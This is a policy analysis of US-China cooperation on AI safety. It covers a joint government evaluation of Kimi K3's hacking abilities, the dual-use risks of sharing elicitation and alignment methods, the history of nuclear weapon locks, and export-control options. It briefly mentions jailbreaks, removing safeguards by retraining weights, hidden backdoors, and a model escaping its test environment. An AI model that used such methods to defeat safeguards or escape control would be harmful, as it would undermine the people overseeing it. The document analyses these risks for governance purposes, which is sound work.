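On 23 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The second is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

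| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 vulnerabilities used to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluators switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so those models would probably do less in ordinary use. Kimi K3's overall score is also based on ExploitBench alone, so it is fairly uncertain.

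Two governments could thus measure the risks of a Chinese model without a research agreement with China. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an evaluator can download them and run every test on its own computers, without help from the developer and without sending anything abroad. US export controls do not restrict the download, and China's proposed controls exempt weights that are already public.

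Moonshot had promised the full weights by 27 July, four days after the institutes' assessment appeared, so they may have used the company's online service instead. In that case, their prompts would have passed through Moonshot's servers. An evaluator whose prompts contain sensitive biological details, for example, would have good reason to wait for the weights.

Independent testing is also expensive for a model this large. Even at half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters would occupy 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a single AI chip. A government institute can afford the hardware more easily than a small university group.

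Evaluators who have the weights can examine a model's internal activity or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. But weights do not contain a readable record of the training data, the methods the developer tried and abandoned, the results of its internal safety tests, or any extra filters on its own online service. If Kimi K3 behaves dangerously, outsiders may be able to show that it does without learning which part of its training caused the behavior.

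The evaluators also cannot examine the next model before its developer releases it. By the time they find a serious flaw in published weights, thousands of people may have copies that nobody can recall. To prevent the flaw, they would need earlier access, which only the developer can give.

### Which work survives

Cross-border safety work is easiest to continue when each side can use public material. Scientists can agree on dangers to avoid, review the published evidence and test the same open model in separate laboratories. Officials can also exchange confidential warnings, because they act for the governments that write the rules.

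Anyone can download the model Kimi K3, but the missing joint work would require someone to share something private, such as an unreleased model, a hidden test set or a detailed account of a failed safeguard. The law allows some of these exchanges, but a researcher must establish that a particular one is legal and persuade an employer to accept the risk.

Public examples may exaggerate this pattern, because joint statements and published assessments are easy to find, while two laboratories that lawfully share private code have little reason to announce it. Some such sharing may continue unnoticed, but if it is widespread, few of the people involved have described it publicly.

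## Would joint safety work give away dangerous capabilities?

Some joint safety work could give away dangerous capabilities, but most of what American and Chinese researchers do together today gives away little because it uses public material. The main risks come from sharing computing power, details of advanced chips, private access to unreleased models, and methods that bring out a model's full abilities. Neither side of the debate has measured how much a rival gains from a joint safety project, so both rely on reasoning, evidence from other sciences and the history of nuclear weapons.

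### The case for restriction

Some safety methods also make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they prefer. This training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following instructions. An American team that helped a Chinese company improve the method would probably improve the company's products too.

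Evaluations can reveal ways to improve a model's performance. To find out the most harm a model could do, testers must find the prompts and tools that make it perform best, a process called elicitation. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in. A tester who shared an unpublished technique like this would give a rival a way to improve its models. If the technique worked on questions about pathogens, it could also help someone misuse a model.

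Engineers who work together also learn things that nobody planned to share. If an American and a Chinese laboratory spent six months building a system to monitor AI agents, a visitor might learn over lunch which training methods the host had tried and abandoned, and so avoid months of failed experiments. An export-control office can't easily check such conversations the way it can check files before they leave.

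Chinese partners may have to pass what they learn to the state. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A professor in Beijing might sincerely promise to keep an American laboratory's results private and later be unable to refuse an official's request. Outsiders cannot tell how often officials use the law to obtain research. The obligation matters only for private material, since the state can already read published work.

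Congressional investigators have made the broadest version of this argument. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) accused Beijing of exploiting open, federally funded research to gain a military advantage. The committee's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) counts more than 1,400 publications from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners, about 800 of which involved Chinese defence organisations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Congressional Investigation Reveals Federal Research Funding Underwrote China’s Expanding Nuclear Program* (2025) summarises another committee report, which makes similar findings about Energy Department money and nuclear research. An article in Force Distance Times (2024) applies the argument to AI safety, which it treats as the latest public good, after health and climate, on which Beijing takes advantage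 of offers to cooperate.

The committee's counts are good evidence that American money often paid for work with Chinese defence institutions. But they cover science in general, and they don't show whether the Chinese partners learned anything they couldn't have learned from the published papers. Some Pentagon officials argued that research should stay open if it was "neither controlled nor classified", according to The Independent. The figures are a stronger reason for an American university to avoid working with a Chinese military college than to avoid working with any Chinese computer scientist.

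Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified to the committee about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI has reported signs of it at several Chinese developers and some university laboratories. This supports the view that some Chinese institutions will take American capabilities if they can. But it suggests that they have easier ways to do so than joining an alignment project, and that a ban on such projects would not stop them.

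### The case for joint work

An AI accident in one country could harm people in another. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make a strong version of this argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They expect that AI systems far more capable than people would by default escape human control. They therefore think a US government race to build such systems first would carry a high risk of both loss of control and war. On this view, winning the race would not protect Americans. Even Barnett and Scher do not favour sharing everything, because they think openly releasing highly capable models would greatly increase misuse.

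The argument also holds under a less bleak forecast. Suppose each country has a 10% chance of causing an AI accident that harms both, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then 19%. A safety method that halved each user country's risk would cut the total to 14.5% if only American developers used it, and to just under 10% if developers in both countries did.

These invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Sharing the method would make Americans safer from accidents as long as the Chinese risk stayed below its original 10%. If the method also made Chinese models so much more powerful that the risk rose above 10%, the United States would do better to keep it private. The calculation also leaves out any military advantage to China, which worries supporters of restriction most.

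University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in joint AI safety work without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing its own development. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management despite accusations of AI theft.

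Contact also produces intelligence. According to Chow, Jeannette Chu, the former US export control attaché, warned that cutting off dialogue would make it harder for Americans to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That may persuade a sceptical official in Washington to support talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to distrust those talks.

Supporters of joint work often add that much of the research is already public. This is a good reason not to restrict co-written papers or tests of published models, since a ban would keep little from China. But it does not justify sharing private material. If the most useful safety findings are already public, keeping the rest private does less to hold back safety work.

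### The risks in each area of research

Bucknall and colleagues identify four kinds of risk. Joint work could advance AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities. It could help a rival more than the country that shares. It could expose secrets about another strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

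They apply these risks to four areas of work. The table summarises their reasoning.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely for most methods | Unlikely for most methods | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Possible, through hidden backdoors |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal if both sides already know the material | Avoidable | No direct route, but states may steer standards in their own favour |
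| Infrastructure | Possible, but probably a small effect | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | Particularly likely |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible, through elicitation methods | Depends on the subject | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can work together more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They do not advise against joint work on infrastructure or evaluations.

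**Verification mechanisms** check existing claims, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Such a check need not reveal anything new about how to build the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare these checks to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

The judgement is less convincing for hardware. An American engineer who helped design a tamper-proof meter for AI chips might have to explain how the chips work, and inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge both risks and point to proposed devices that do not depend on a chip's internal design. Their case is stronger for software, such as a watermark that identifies AI-generated images. Both countries could develop it in public and pay outsiders to look for backdoors.

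**Protocols** are written procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or a list of steps for assessing a model. They carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. More detailed protocols are usually more useful, but the detail may be sensitive. An agreement to report serious incidents reveals nothing, for example, while a report on how a model escaped its test environment might teach someone to repeat the attack.

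Politics can also distort protocols. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception, but they describe how Chinese participants have promoted telecommunications standards that favour Chinese companies.

**Evaluations** vary too much to judge as a group. The concern about elicitation applies only to techniques that developers keep private, not to those that have been public for years, such as telling a model to "think step by step." Tests of whether a model spreads falsehoods or behaves consistently across languages reveal little of military value, and Chinese and American testers each have language skills that the other side needs.

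Bucknall and colleagues may understate how much evaluations can advance AI. They expect only indirect effects, such as developers competing for higher scores. But developers can also train a model on a test that a computer can mark, by rewarding the model for each correct answer. A good private test of hacking ability could therefore help a laboratory train a model that is better at hacking.

The safest evaluations to share are often the least relevant to catastrophic risks. Two governments could easily compare tests for biased answers, but they would learn more about a shared danger by comparing tests for biological weapons capabilities, and export law already restricts some details of those tests. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure environments that let one side run a test without seeing the other's data. If these prove reliable, they could ease the problem.

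**Infrastructure** includes testing software and computing clusters. Public testing software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, carries little risk. A shared cluster is harder to justify. Bucknall and colleagues argue that each side would see what the other was doing, so a rival could not easily gain a secret advantage. But US chip controls aim to limit China's computing power, so even open use of American chips would give a Chinese group something the controls are meant to deny it, unless the partners kept the cluster small or restricted it to agreed experiments.

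The analysis rests on expert judgement rather than experiments. It does not estimate the benefits of cooperation, so it cannot show whether a risky project is worthwhile. It also does not separately assess interpretability or alignment training, which make up much of the field. The example of human feedback suggests alignment training would be one of the harder areas for cooperation. Interpretability work on published models looks easier because both sides already have the weights, but a tool that locates a model's faults could also help its developer improve it.

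### Sharing weapon locks with the Soviet Union

Nuclear weapons offer a historical test of these arguments. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, basic designs for permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent anyone without authority from detonating a nuclear weapon.

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines transfers of nuclear safety and security technology. Bucknall and colleagues cite it to explain why the Soviet case succeeded. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

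This supports joint work on AI safety, but only under similar conditions. The Americans shared a basic idea that the Soviets could apply to their own weapons. They did not need to send engineers into Soviet weapons plants or reveal American warhead designs.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier contact between the two countries helped, and that a lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

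### What the United States withheld from China

Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982. Chinese specialists asked for help with weapon locks, and Agnew took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

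The legal objection was debatable. The treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also forbids them to help states without nuclear weapons to make them. China had already tested a bomb in 1964, and a lock is not a weapon, so sharing a basic design seems compatible with both rules. This question did not arise when the Americans helped the Soviets, because the treaty did not yet exist. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

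China's interest in weapon safety continued into the 1990s. In 1994 Los Alamos specialists concluded that Chinese weapons probably lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident. Hecker proposed including weapon safety in an exchange programme between US and Chinese laboratories, but the State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and securing nuclear materials.

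Treaty law seems to have mattered less this time. According to Hecker, most officials worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Lack of contact does not fully explain the decision either, because Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978. RAND's explanation fits the 1982 refusal better.

The refusals may not have kept the locks from China. By 1994, Hecker and colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with them. If that suspicion was correct, the United States failed to prevent the transfer and also missed a chance to influence the safety of Chinese weapons.

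### Espionage and the end of the exchanges

The worry about espionage had a real basis. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. A House committee led by Christopher Cox later concluded that China had stolen American weapon designs. The laboratory exchanges collapsed after the committee's findings became public in 1999.

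A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah examined the damage that year. It agreed that China had obtained secret information through espionage and had probably sped up parts of its weapons development. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts for safety rather than ending them.

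The exchange programme is an unlikely source of the W88 information because its joint projects began in 1997, two years after the informant came forward. The dates alone don't rule out earlier visits as the source, though Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Hecker helped to create the programme and has an interest in defending it, but the Jeremiah panel's findings support much of this account.

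When both sides tried to resume the exchanges, the legality of the earlier cooperation came up again. From late 2003, a Chinese general insisted on a written American statement that it had been legal and had benefited both countries. A senior US official could get agreement on legality but not on mutual benefit, so the weapons laboratories did not resume their programme.

Less sensitive work continued. American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive materials before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026.

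### How far do weapon locks resemble AI safeguards?

Security for model weights is the closest AI counterpart to a weapon lock. Both stop unauthorised people from using something dangerous, and neither makes it more powerful. If Chinese developers protected their most capable models better, Americans would face less danger from criminals who might steal those models. The two countries could agree on what a secure facility must do without describing their own defences.

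The comparison with a lock on a weapon fits alignment training less well, because a lock restricts access to the weapon, while alignment changes how the model itself behaves. To explain a new alignment method in enough detail for a rival to use it, an American developer might have to reveal how it trains its models. The method might also make the rival's model a better product, as training on human feedback has done for other models.

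Some nuclear safety work had the same problem. In October 1994, while Hecker's delegation was visiting Chinese weapons scientists, China tested principles for a more advanced warhead. China's last series of tests produced warheads that were smaller and lighter as well as safer. An American who had helped with safety in those years might have found it hard to avoid also helping to make the warheads smaller and lighter.

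AI safeguards are also easier to remove than the lock on a stolen warhead, because anyone with a model's weights can try to train them away. Sharing a safeguard with a Chinese developer therefore gives less protection if that developer later publishes its model's weights.

RAND suggests that US talks with China could focus on the systems that govern AI models rather than on core technical information about their abilities. Incident reporting and standards for protecting weights fit that description and meet the conditions that made the Soviet transfer possible. Private elicitation methods do not, because they can make a rival's models more capable even when both countries want to prevent accidents.

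## How could the law make room for safety research?

US agencies could remove much of the legal doubt about testing with allies by publishing guidance and creating a narrow licence exception, without a new Act of Congress. Work with China is harder to accommodate. Most published proposals leave it out, and the best existing model, an exclusion for people who report software flaws, does not exempt exports to organisations on the Entity List.

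The table sets out the main options, from the least ambitious to the most.

| Option | Text it would change | Who would qualify | Would it help work with China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and faster licensing | None | Anyone doing genuine evaluations | Slightly |
| Exception for evaluations | EAR and ITAR | Approved organisations, with specialists from low-risk countries | Almost certainly not |
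| General authorisations | Orders or rulings under the EAR and ITAR | AI companies and their vetted staff | Possibly, on paper |
| Sanctions licence | OFAC's regulations | US persons working with sanctioned researchers | Only with partners under sanctions |
| Government channels | Little or none | Government institutes and those who work through them | Yes, if both governments agree |
| Review agency with allied recognition | A new statute | Accredited evaluators and allied governments | No |

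### Guidance and faster licensing

Bloomfield and colleagues ask BIS and the State Department to confirm publicly that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security. They want the agencies to explain which licences suit this work and to review applications within a guaranteed time. Developers usually test for chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers at the same time, so the agencies should address those too.

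BIS could settle the doubt about section 744.6 of the EAR, which forbids Americans to support weapons programmes, with one sentence of guidance stating that a good-faith evaluation needs no licence under that section. An American testing a model alone could then ask it harder questions without fear of prison. The statement would not release information to anyone abroad, so it would carry little security risk.

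An agency can easily abandon its guidance, however. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, for example, departed from BIS's published opinions on cloud services. Guidance would still protect individual testers if BIS later changed its position, because prosecutors would struggle to prove a wilful violation by somebody who had followed the agency's published advice at the time.

Two articles in Just Security call for guidance on related questions. The one on model outputs argues that no developer can block every answer containing export-controlled information, so the agencies should expect the most from developers on the most sensitive technologies. It also argues that the agencies should consider whether foreign models already give the same answers.

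The other Just Security article, on foreign staff, recommends that the government publish a framework for vetting people who use sensitive models. It cites section 126.18 of the ITAR, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from military data. In certain cases an employer can instead screen staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. A similar framework could help Chinese nationals at American laboratories, because vetting would cover their conduct as well as their nationality. It would not help a colleague in Beijing or change the ITAR policy of denial for Chinese nationals.

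### An exception for evaluations

Bloomfield and colleagues also propose a new licence exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the ITAR. Approved organisations could then test models with foreign specialists, and repair the weaknesses they found, without applying for each person. The proposal suggests several possible safeguards:

- limiting the exception to people from specified low-risk countries;
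- requiring organisations to have biosecurity procedures and screen their staff;
- requiring them to keep evaluation records for the government to inspect;
- auditing them periodically.

The EAR half of the exception would have a limited effect, because colleagues from Australia Group countries can already see most of this information without a licence. It would mainly help researchers share information about ricin and saxitoxin, and work with specialists from friendly countries outside the group. The ITAR half would matter more, because allies have no similar relief for data on military biological agents.

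Governments also have the most reason to protect those data, and an audit finds a leak only after it has happened. Supporters can reply that a poorly tested model might give dangerous help to far more people than a screened team of specialists would. That reply is persuasive when the foreign specialist has knowledge the American team lacks, but weaker when an American could do the same test.

The proposal leaves open how an organisation would win approval. Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025), in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, suggest a system that could serve this purpose, although they designed it to clarify liability for biological harm. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would write biosecurity standards after public consultation. A federal accreditation programme would then approve outside evaluators, who would certify companies that met the standards. Hopkins and colleagues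 criticise a California bill on certification because developers could choose the least demanding certifier.

BIS could let accredited evaluators use the exception, but accreditation would mainly show that a firm tests models well. BIS would need separate evidence that the firm could keep dangerous results secure.

The 2025 control on model weights offers another way to decide who qualifies. Perkins Coie explains that its waiver for permanent staff depended on where the employer had its headquarters. A Chinese engineer at a Californian company could have used that waiver, but would probably not qualify under Bloomfield and colleagues' safeguards, which consider the specialist's own country.

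### OpenAI's request for general authorisations

OpenAI asked for broader permission in its October 2025 letter to the White House science office. It wants the office to direct BIS and the State Department either to authorise exports and deemed exports for safety work in general or to confirm that companies need no authorisation. The request covers CBRN work "and other sensitive domains", which could include tests of hacking ability.

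The letter does not list eligible countries, so a Chinese national who passed a company's vetting might qualify on paper, though the agencies would be unlikely to agree. The request is narrower in that it mentions only companies, and universities and non-profit evaluators would want the agencies to name them too.

The letter's main weakness is that it doesn't define "vetted personnel" or safety work. If companies set their own definitions, they could describe ordinary product development as safety work and share it freely. OpenAI took a better approach in the same letter when it asked the Justice Department to give companies immunity when they test whether models produce child sexual abuse material. For that testing, OpenAI accepted strict containment and protocols cleared by a Justice Department office or a similarly reputable body. BIS could require the same containment and clearance for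 CBRN testing.

### A sanctions licence for safety exchange

Neither OpenAI nor Bloomfield and colleagues ask OFAC for anything, but an export licence from BIS does not permit a service that sanctions forbid. OFAC could permit such services for safety research by issuing a general licence, as it did for publishing in 2004.

Unlike the Iran publishing licence, a safety licence could cover joint software development as well as papers. For organisations on the SDN list, it could allow peer review and joint test design while forbidding payments. OFAC would have to add the licence to the regulations for each sanctions programme it wanted to cover.

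A blocked organisation might use the help to improve its own models, including for military work. OFAC could reduce that risk by excluding anyone it had blocked for weapons development and by limiting the licence to tests whose results the partners intended to publish. With those limits, the licence would mostly protect conference organisers and academic co-authors. It would not let an American send private code to Zhipu, because BIS imposes that restriction.

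### Government channels

Governments can also share sensitive findings across borders themselves, and Licence Exception GOV already covers some of these exchanges. An American laboratory could therefore give a finding to CAISI and let officials decide whether a foreign institute should receive it.

The proposals in OpenAI's letter would make that first step easier. Lehane asks the government to make CAISI the main point of contact for developers and to protect sensitive technical data they share with it from freedom-of-information requests. The letter does not propose passing the data on to other countries.

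This route suits work with China better than a general exception does, because officials can judge each disclosure separately. For example, they could warn Beijing about a failed safeguard but leave out the dangerous answers the model gave. But scientists would depend on officials' priorities. Officials might hold a warning until the next round of trade talks, and a company might not want the government to have its secrets. Such a channel would work better for urgent dangers than for everyday research.

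CAISI would also need more people. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

### A review agency and allied recognition

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to turn CAISI into the core of an independent agency. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release and accredit outside evaluators. If someone reported an urgent danger, the agency would check the claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing, with independent evidence, within 30 days.

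The remedy would depend on the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, the government might require only a repair and closer monitoring. If these rules had applied in June 2026, the government could have let British testers keep their access while ordering Anthropic to fix the flaw that Amazon found.

Rasser would then invite allies to recognise one another's security evaluations, starting with CAISI's international network of ten governments and adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Common testing standards would follow, and export controls would come last, as a long-term goal. Even this plan would therefore do little at first to reduce the number of licences researchers need.

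Critics expect the industry to capture such an agency, or politicians to use it against companies they dislike. Rasser replies that the June order already showed both dangers, because it began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary and officials settled it behind closed doors. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published findings and public funding would reduce the risk. The comparison with the June order is fair, but it is not evidence that Congress would fund the agency or protect its independence.

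### Have the agencies acted?

BIS does not appear to have adopted any of these proposals, but it has shown that it will exempt uses it considers harmless. Its latest major AI rule, the November 2026 rule on chips and data centres, excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, from the new licence requirement for data centres. The rule's summary lists no similar exclusion for safety testing. Researchers can ask for one before the comment period ends in January, although it would concern computing power rather than confidential test results.

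The White House's June 2026 memorandum on partnerships with AI companies helps somewhat with vetting staff, but it does not provide the general framework that Just Security was still calling for a month later.

### The exclusion for reporting software flaws

Export regulators have faced a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control technology related to "intrusion software", which can break into computers. BIS proposed American rules in May 2015. According to *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*, many commenters feared that the broad wording would discourage "white hat" research, in which people look for flaws so that someone can fix them.

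The group changed its text in 2017, and BIS put the changes into American law with an interim rule in October 2021 (govinfo). The correction came more than six years after the first American proposal, which is longer than AI researchers could reasonably wait for a similar one.

Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) reproduces the exclusion, a note under which two controls on intrusion technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response.'" A second note preserves governments' right to check compliance.

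What researchers may share depends mostly on the definition of vulnerability disclosure. The law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools* quotes it as "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with" those responsible for dealing with it. The definition therefore covers a exchange based on what the sender is doing and who receives the information, rather than the sender's job or the recipient's nationality. An American can explain an attack to a Chinese company so that the company can repair its own product.

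Even this definition left difficult cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) contain at least 30 questions, including whether an exporter can rely on the exclusion when the aim is to improve a customer's security generally rather than to fix a particular flaw.

BIS also created a licence exception for cybersecurity items, which it revised in May 2022 after public comments. According to the version on govinfo, the exception permits exports to most destinations except in certain circumstances. Researchers thus got an exclusion for urgent exchanges and a standing permission for more ordinary ones, and AI testers could ask for both.

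One limit of the exclusion as a template is that it only removes technology from particular entries on the control list. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the technology then becomes EAR99. A private warning to Zhipu would still be restricted, because Zhipu's Entity List entry covers EAR99 items too.

Second, reporting a software flaw helps its owner remove the danger, but reporting a flaw in an AI model does not always do so. If a tester reports a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, the developer can block the prompt. But if the tester also sends the pathogen recipe that the model produced, fixing the model will not make the recipe harmless. The cybersecurity wording fits disclosure of the prompt much better than disclosure of the recipe.

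### How would a rule define safety research?

Any exception needs a definition that a lawyer can apply. Consider this illustrative version:

> "AI safety research" means work whose main purpose is to find, measure or reduce a danger from an AI system, and which does not substantially improve the system's other abilities.

An interpretability paper that explains why a model deceives its users easily meets the definition, but it gains almost nothing, because the EAR already exclude work that its authors intend to publish. The definition could do harm if universities assumed that papers outside it needed permission, so a drafter would have to state that the existing exclusions still applied.

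A dangerous-capability evaluation also meets the definition, since its purpose is to measure a danger. But its records may include instructions for making a toxin, or a private technique that makes the model better at many tasks. The definition would let someone share the instructions with anyone, even though the evaluation's good purpose does not change what they contain. The technique might not meet the second half of the definition, but testers may not know how widely it works until they have shared and tried it.

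Training on human feedback is even harder to classify, because it can make a model both more obedient and more useful. A strict official would not count it as safety research, and a lenient one would admit much of a company's product development. Asking for the developer's "main purpose" does not help much, because the same engineers may want both results.

A drafter could instead copy the cybersecurity rule and define an act:

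> "Safety disclosure" means reporting a dangerous behaviour or failed safeguard to those responsible for correcting it, or analysing it with them, while sharing only the technical detail needed to correct it.

The table compares the two definitions.

| Work | Definition by purpose | Definition by act |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability paper | Covered, but already free to share | Not covered, but already free to share |
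| Scores and failed prompts from a dangerous-capability evaluation | Covered | Covered when the tester reports them to the developer |
| Dangerous answers from the same evaluation | Covered, which is too generous | Covered only if the repair requires them |
| Training method that improves obedience and performance | Unclear | Covered only as far as a particular repair requires it |

The second definition is safer and easier to enforce, but it would not support a long joint project on alignment training. It also would not cover the start of an evaluation, when a developer shows test material to a British specialist, because the developer is not reporting a fault to somebody who can correct it. An exception for approved evaluators would have to cover that step.

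Where BIS puts the definition matters as much as its wording. Neither a note to a control-list entry nor a licence exception would generally help with listed organisations. Only an exclusion from the EAR as a whole, such as the one for public technical standards, would let an American send a private warning to Zhipu without a licence. BIS would have most reason to resist such an exclusion, so supporters would do best to ask for one that covers only warnings about specific faults.

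### Proposals to restrict joint research

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would end most joint AI research with China. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would forbid US persons to conduct AI research "in collaboration with" any university, laboratory or company organised under Chinese law. The ban would cover Hong Kong and Macau, as well as work with a Chinese national employed by one of those institutions.

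Unlike the SIRA Act, Hawley's bill would apply to privately funded work and to partners who are not on any list. It contains no exception for safety work, published results or fundamental research, so co-writing an open alignment paper with a colleague at Peking University would be illegal.

A second ban covers transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from China. On a plain reading, an American could break it by emailing a published paper to someone in Beijing. The bill would also prohibit importing AI technology developed in China. If downloading counts as importing, American evaluators could no longer download the weights of models such as Kimi K3 for testing, and would know less about the dangers of Chinese AI.

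An individual who broke the research ban could be fined up to $1 million, and an organisation up to $100 million. Violators would also lose their federal grants and contracts, and could not receive federal financial assistance for five years. The bill adds the offence to immigration law's list of offences that can lead to deportation, so a Chinese-born professor with a green card would risk more than an American colleague who co-wrote the same paper.

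Hawley introduced the bill shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he argued that American economic superiority required "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, accept that China's military use of AI is a legitimate concern but expect the Hawley bill to hurt the United States. They argue that its definition of AI is so broad that it covers all software. American developers also depend on public tools, such as PyTorch, that contain code from Chinese engineers. Gupta and Reddie report that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author. These figures show how much existing work a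 ban would affect, but not how much of that work concerns safety.

They also observe that companies now put basic AI research into products within days. This supports Hawley's case, because open research may help a rival's industry sooner than it once did. But a ban on joint work would do little to prevent that, because Chinese companies could still read what Americans published without Chinese collaborators.

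Gupta and Reddie thought the bill unlikely to pass without heavy changes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows one sponsor, no amendments and no action since the day Hawley introduced it, when the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though Hawley or another member could then reintroduce it.

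Other proposals would give the government more control over AI systems themselves. Cremean describes the ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan bill that would let BIS control exports of certain AI systems, and the Remote Access Security Act. Both could require licences for the model access that foreign testers need, though neither is aimed at joint research. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

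Some people who worry about dangerous AI also favour tighter borders, so support for safety research does not necessarily extend to doing it with foreigners. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reports on the October platform of Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger limits on AI.

Officials may also value the freedom that vague rules give them. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, has described export controls as a way to restrain AI laboratories. A clear exemption for foreign safety testers would give officials less power to do so.
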